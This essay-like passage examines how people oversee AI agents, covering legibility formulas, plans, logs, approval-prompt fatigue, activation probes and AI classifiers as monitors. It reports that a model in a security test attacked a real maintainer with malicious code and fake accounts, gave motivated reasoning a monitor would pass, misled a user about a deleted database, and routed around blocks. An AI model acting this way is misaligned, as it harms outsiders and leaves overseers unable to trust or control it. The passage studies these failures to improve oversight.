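To infer the goal, the watcher compares the path so far with the cheapest way of reaching each possible goal *G*:

P(*G* | path so far) ∝ P(*G*) × exp(−[cost so far + cheapest cost from here to *G*]) ÷ exp(−cheapest cost from the start to *G*)

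The legibility of the whole motion is the average probability that the watcher gives to the true goal, with more weight on the early moments:

legibility(*ξ*) = ∫ P(true goal | path up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* ÷ ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*, where *f*(*t*) = *T* − *t* and *T* is the length of the motion

Suppose two cups stand side by side, the easiest path to either takes 10 units of effort, and the watcher thinks each is equally likely to be the target. Halfway along a straight path to the left cup, the arm has used 5 units and needs another 5 to reach the left cup or 5.5 to reach the right one. The watcher then gives the left cup a probability of 62%. If the arm instead swings out to the left, it may have used 5.5 units and need 5 more for the left cup but 7 for the right. The probability rises to 88%, although the whole path now takes 10.5 units and is less predictable.

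Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found in *Generating Legible Motion* that exaggerating a robot's motion helped only up to a point, beyond which people became confused and much less sure what the robot intended.

Software agents face the same trade-off. If a user asks an agent to make a failing test pass, opening the test file reveals little about its goal, because an agent trying to repair the program and one trying to weaken the test might both start there. Reproducing the fault in the program first would take longer but make the goal clearer. The formulas are harder to apply here because they require a short list of possible goals and a score for every path, and the user has neither.

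Research on automation adds that operators, unlike people watching robot arms, must be able to intervene. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) call for observability and directability, meaning that users can see what the machine is doing and will do next, and can redirect it fluently when they see a need.

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) say a machine should make its targets, states, capacities, intentions, changes and upcoming actions obvious. They also want it to help limit the time and effort spent on coordination, which conflicts with showing all of this. They point out that a more adaptive machine may be harder to predict. People often predict a colleague's actions by imagining what they would do themselves, but Klein and colleagues warn that this usually fails with machines. The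 temptation to try it must be stronger with an agent that writes fluent English.

### Plans and logs

When an agent presents its plan in advance, the user can see what it will do next, and partly why, while it is still easy to change course. Users seem to read these plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its requests for permission. Some of that gap must arise because a plan contains more decisions to disagree with.

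A plan doesn't guarantee what the agent will do, however. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people supervising agents on a screen that showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions. Eight participants described switching back and forth between the two, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so fast. It would be more useful to tell the operator when the agent departs from the plan. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59% of developers who had intervened because an agent changed too much wanted it to check in when it departed from the plan, compared with 34% of other developers.

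Logs record what the agent did. If the software keeps the log, the operator doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account, which misled Jason Lemkin about his deleted database. But in Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions, and 58% found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents.

Large logs are too long for people to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, which the company carried out after finding that Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed those. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 77 years of full-time work. The search found no other cases as serious, but that conclusion depends on an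 AI model's reading of the transcripts.

### A model that judged one way and acted another

Neither a plan nor a log reliably shows why an agent does something. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a user can also ask the agent why it did something. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what produced the action.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes a case that tests both kinds of evidence. In July 2026, the institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. No harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting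 incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. In Dragan's terms, nobody had predicted the action, even though the goal was clear all along.

The model had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. To test how much this belief mattered, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reconstructed the moment just before the attack, this time with simulated tools. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model was reading, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise or that the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

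After about four edits, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it continued the task instead, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" worked much better, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would do harm. This gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Even so, a user can't find out what an agent will do by asking what it thinks would be wrong. Sarter and Woods's pilots with inert knowledge likewise gave the right rule when asked but had left it out of their own procedure.

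The written reasoning was not much more reassuring. When models attacked, they considered harm to real people in only 11–57% of runs, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also gave bad arguments for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning".

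Mythos 5 may have been acting on its bad arguments, or its reasoning may have been unfaithful, produced to fit an action it would have taken anyway. The second explanation fits the experiment better, since more evidence against the arguments did not stop the attacks. But the model may have weighed the evidence differently while working on the task than when answering a question. Either possibility is a problem for monitoring. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning justified what it did.

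Written reasoning can still show what would make an agent stop. The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 1%. When Mythos 5 held back, it was mostly because of practical barriers described in its reasoning, such as failing a test designed to keep out bots. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or, in one run, "categorically out of scope and not something I will do". Logs of runs without an attack would look much the same for both models, but only Mythos 5 is likely to attack once the barrier is gone. Newer models also more often recognized the exercise as a test of their alignment, which makes their good behavior weaker evidence.

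### Measuring activations

All of this evidence about motives comes from text the models wrote, which Järviniemi and colleagues list as a limitation. Activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, offer a possible check. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on activations from labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and apply it to new cases. For Mythos 5, a useful probe would detect whether the model was treating the maintainer as a real person when it attacked.

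A probe could help answer Wiener's "why is it doing that?" when the written reasons are misleading. But it can only detect a state that somebody has thought of and found examples of, so it does not solve the problem of unlisted modes. It may also respond to something that merely accompanies the labelled state, such as the topic of the conversation. Ordinary users of a commercial model can't see its activations, so they have to rely on the developer to measure them and report the result.

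### Do people read approval prompts?

An approval prompt lets the user see what the agent will do next and prevent it. Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the requests were fine.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true numbers are probably worse, because people don't always notice when they become less careful. In a study of 12 users, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users were often unaware of their lapses in oversight.

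Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review an agent's actions carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that was not significant. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, which could matter because heavy users may both hear about more problems and click through more prompts.

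Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% of those who saw the request early in the session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The result fits Jarvis's account of pilots who stop checking an instrument that never shows anything they need to act on. But the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where none of their own code was at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for its own feature. Developers working on a live system would probably catch more than one in seven. If they did much better than pilots, who often missed conflicts when automation asked for their consent, that difference would still need explaining.

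### One person, several agents

Supervising several agents makes careful reading even harder. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". At that rate, a single agent would produce 360 prompts an hour, and reading each for 20 seconds would take two hours.

The table assumes an agent with far fewer prompts, 30 an hour. A glance takes 3 seconds. A proper check takes 20, and a supervisor who has just been looking at another agent may need 15 more to remember what this one is doing.

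| Agents | Prompts per hour | Minutes per hour at 20 seconds | Minutes per hour at 35 seconds | Minutes per hour at 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 35 | 3 |
| 4 | 120 | 40 | 70 | 6 |
| 6 | 180 | 60 | 105 | 9 |

A supervisor who has to recall each agent's task doesn't have enough time for four agents. Delays begin with fewer agents, because prompts arrive at uneven intervals and one agent has to wait while the supervisor deals with another. The supervisor can keep up by only glancing at each prompt, but nothing on the screen shows that they have stopped checking.

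Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. Four agents would produce 2,400 prompts in that time. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, the supervisor would face two or three dangerous ones a week. A supervisor who caught 13.6% of them, the testers' overall rate, would let about two through. Since four agents produce 50 prompts in 25 minutes, the 5% rate may be more realistic for most of the week.

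These inputs are assumptions, and a tool that asked less often would change the result. Users can also supervise in other ways. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. Wu and colleagues cite Claude Code records in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Those users may have moved their attention to where it is more useful, but interrupting is too late once the agent has done something that can't be undone.

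### Show more, show less, limit the agent, or let another AI watch

Researchers and developers disagree about what to do instead. One proposal is to show operators more of the agent's internal state, including its reasoning and perhaps measurements of its activations. Investigators need this. Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the Mythos 5 incident at all without the written reasoning.

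During the work, though, more information can lead to worse decisions. Auto mode's classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. When Anthropic's engineers also gave it the agent's own messages and the results of its actions, it became worse at judging actions that went beyond what the user wanted. They think the longer transcript was harder to read and left more room for the agent's framing to influence the verdict. They tested an AI classifier, but a tired person reading a long transcript would probably have the same difficulty.

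Heymann and Degani's approach suggests showing only an action's consequences and the authority behind it. The prompt for the branch cleanup might read "permanently deletes 14 shared branches, three with unfinished work" instead of displaying a command. Some evidence supports giving people something concrete to check. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without close review, though they may simply be more careful.

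But something has to work out the consequences first. Uploading code, for example, is routine unless the destination is public, which makes it a leak. If the agent describes the consequences, the description will include the agent's own mistakes. Mythos 5 would presumably have described its target as simulated. People also struggle to write rules about consequences in advance. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that the participants wrote blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to an AI model. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which returned the decision to a prompt.

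A third approach is to restrict agents to a short list of authority levels that software enforces, such as reading only, editing one folder, or acting outside it. The operator then has modes that can be listed again, and doesn't have to know what the agent plans to do to a live database if the agent can't reach one. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 82% were more willing to grant permissions in an isolated environment.

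But much of the most valuable work requires a high level, where operators can predict little from the list about what the agent will do. People also choose higher levels for convenience. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with nearly all permission checks off. The enforced level can also differ from the one people think they have set. In the four security tests in which Claude models broke into real systems, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. This is mode confusion in the original sense, because somebody could have checked the access setting.

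The remaining option is to have other AI systems monitor the automation. They don't get bored, and the classifier in Anthropic's test performed no worse as sessions got longer. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is only suggestive because users chose their own modes and an AI model graded the sessions.

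An AI watcher can make the same mistakes as the agent it watches. In an earlier test, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what employees wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, when a user wrote "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, both the agent and the classifier wrongly treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history.

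A watcher could still make human approval more useful by filtering what reaches the person. In that test the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the classifier would stop about five in every 1,000, and roughly one in six of those would be dangerous. The supervisor of four agents would have about 12 decisions a week instead of 2,400, and would have time to investigate each one. Claude Code doesn't currently work this way, because the agent usually looks for another route after a block instead of asking. The supervisor would also never see the dangerous actions that the classifier missed.
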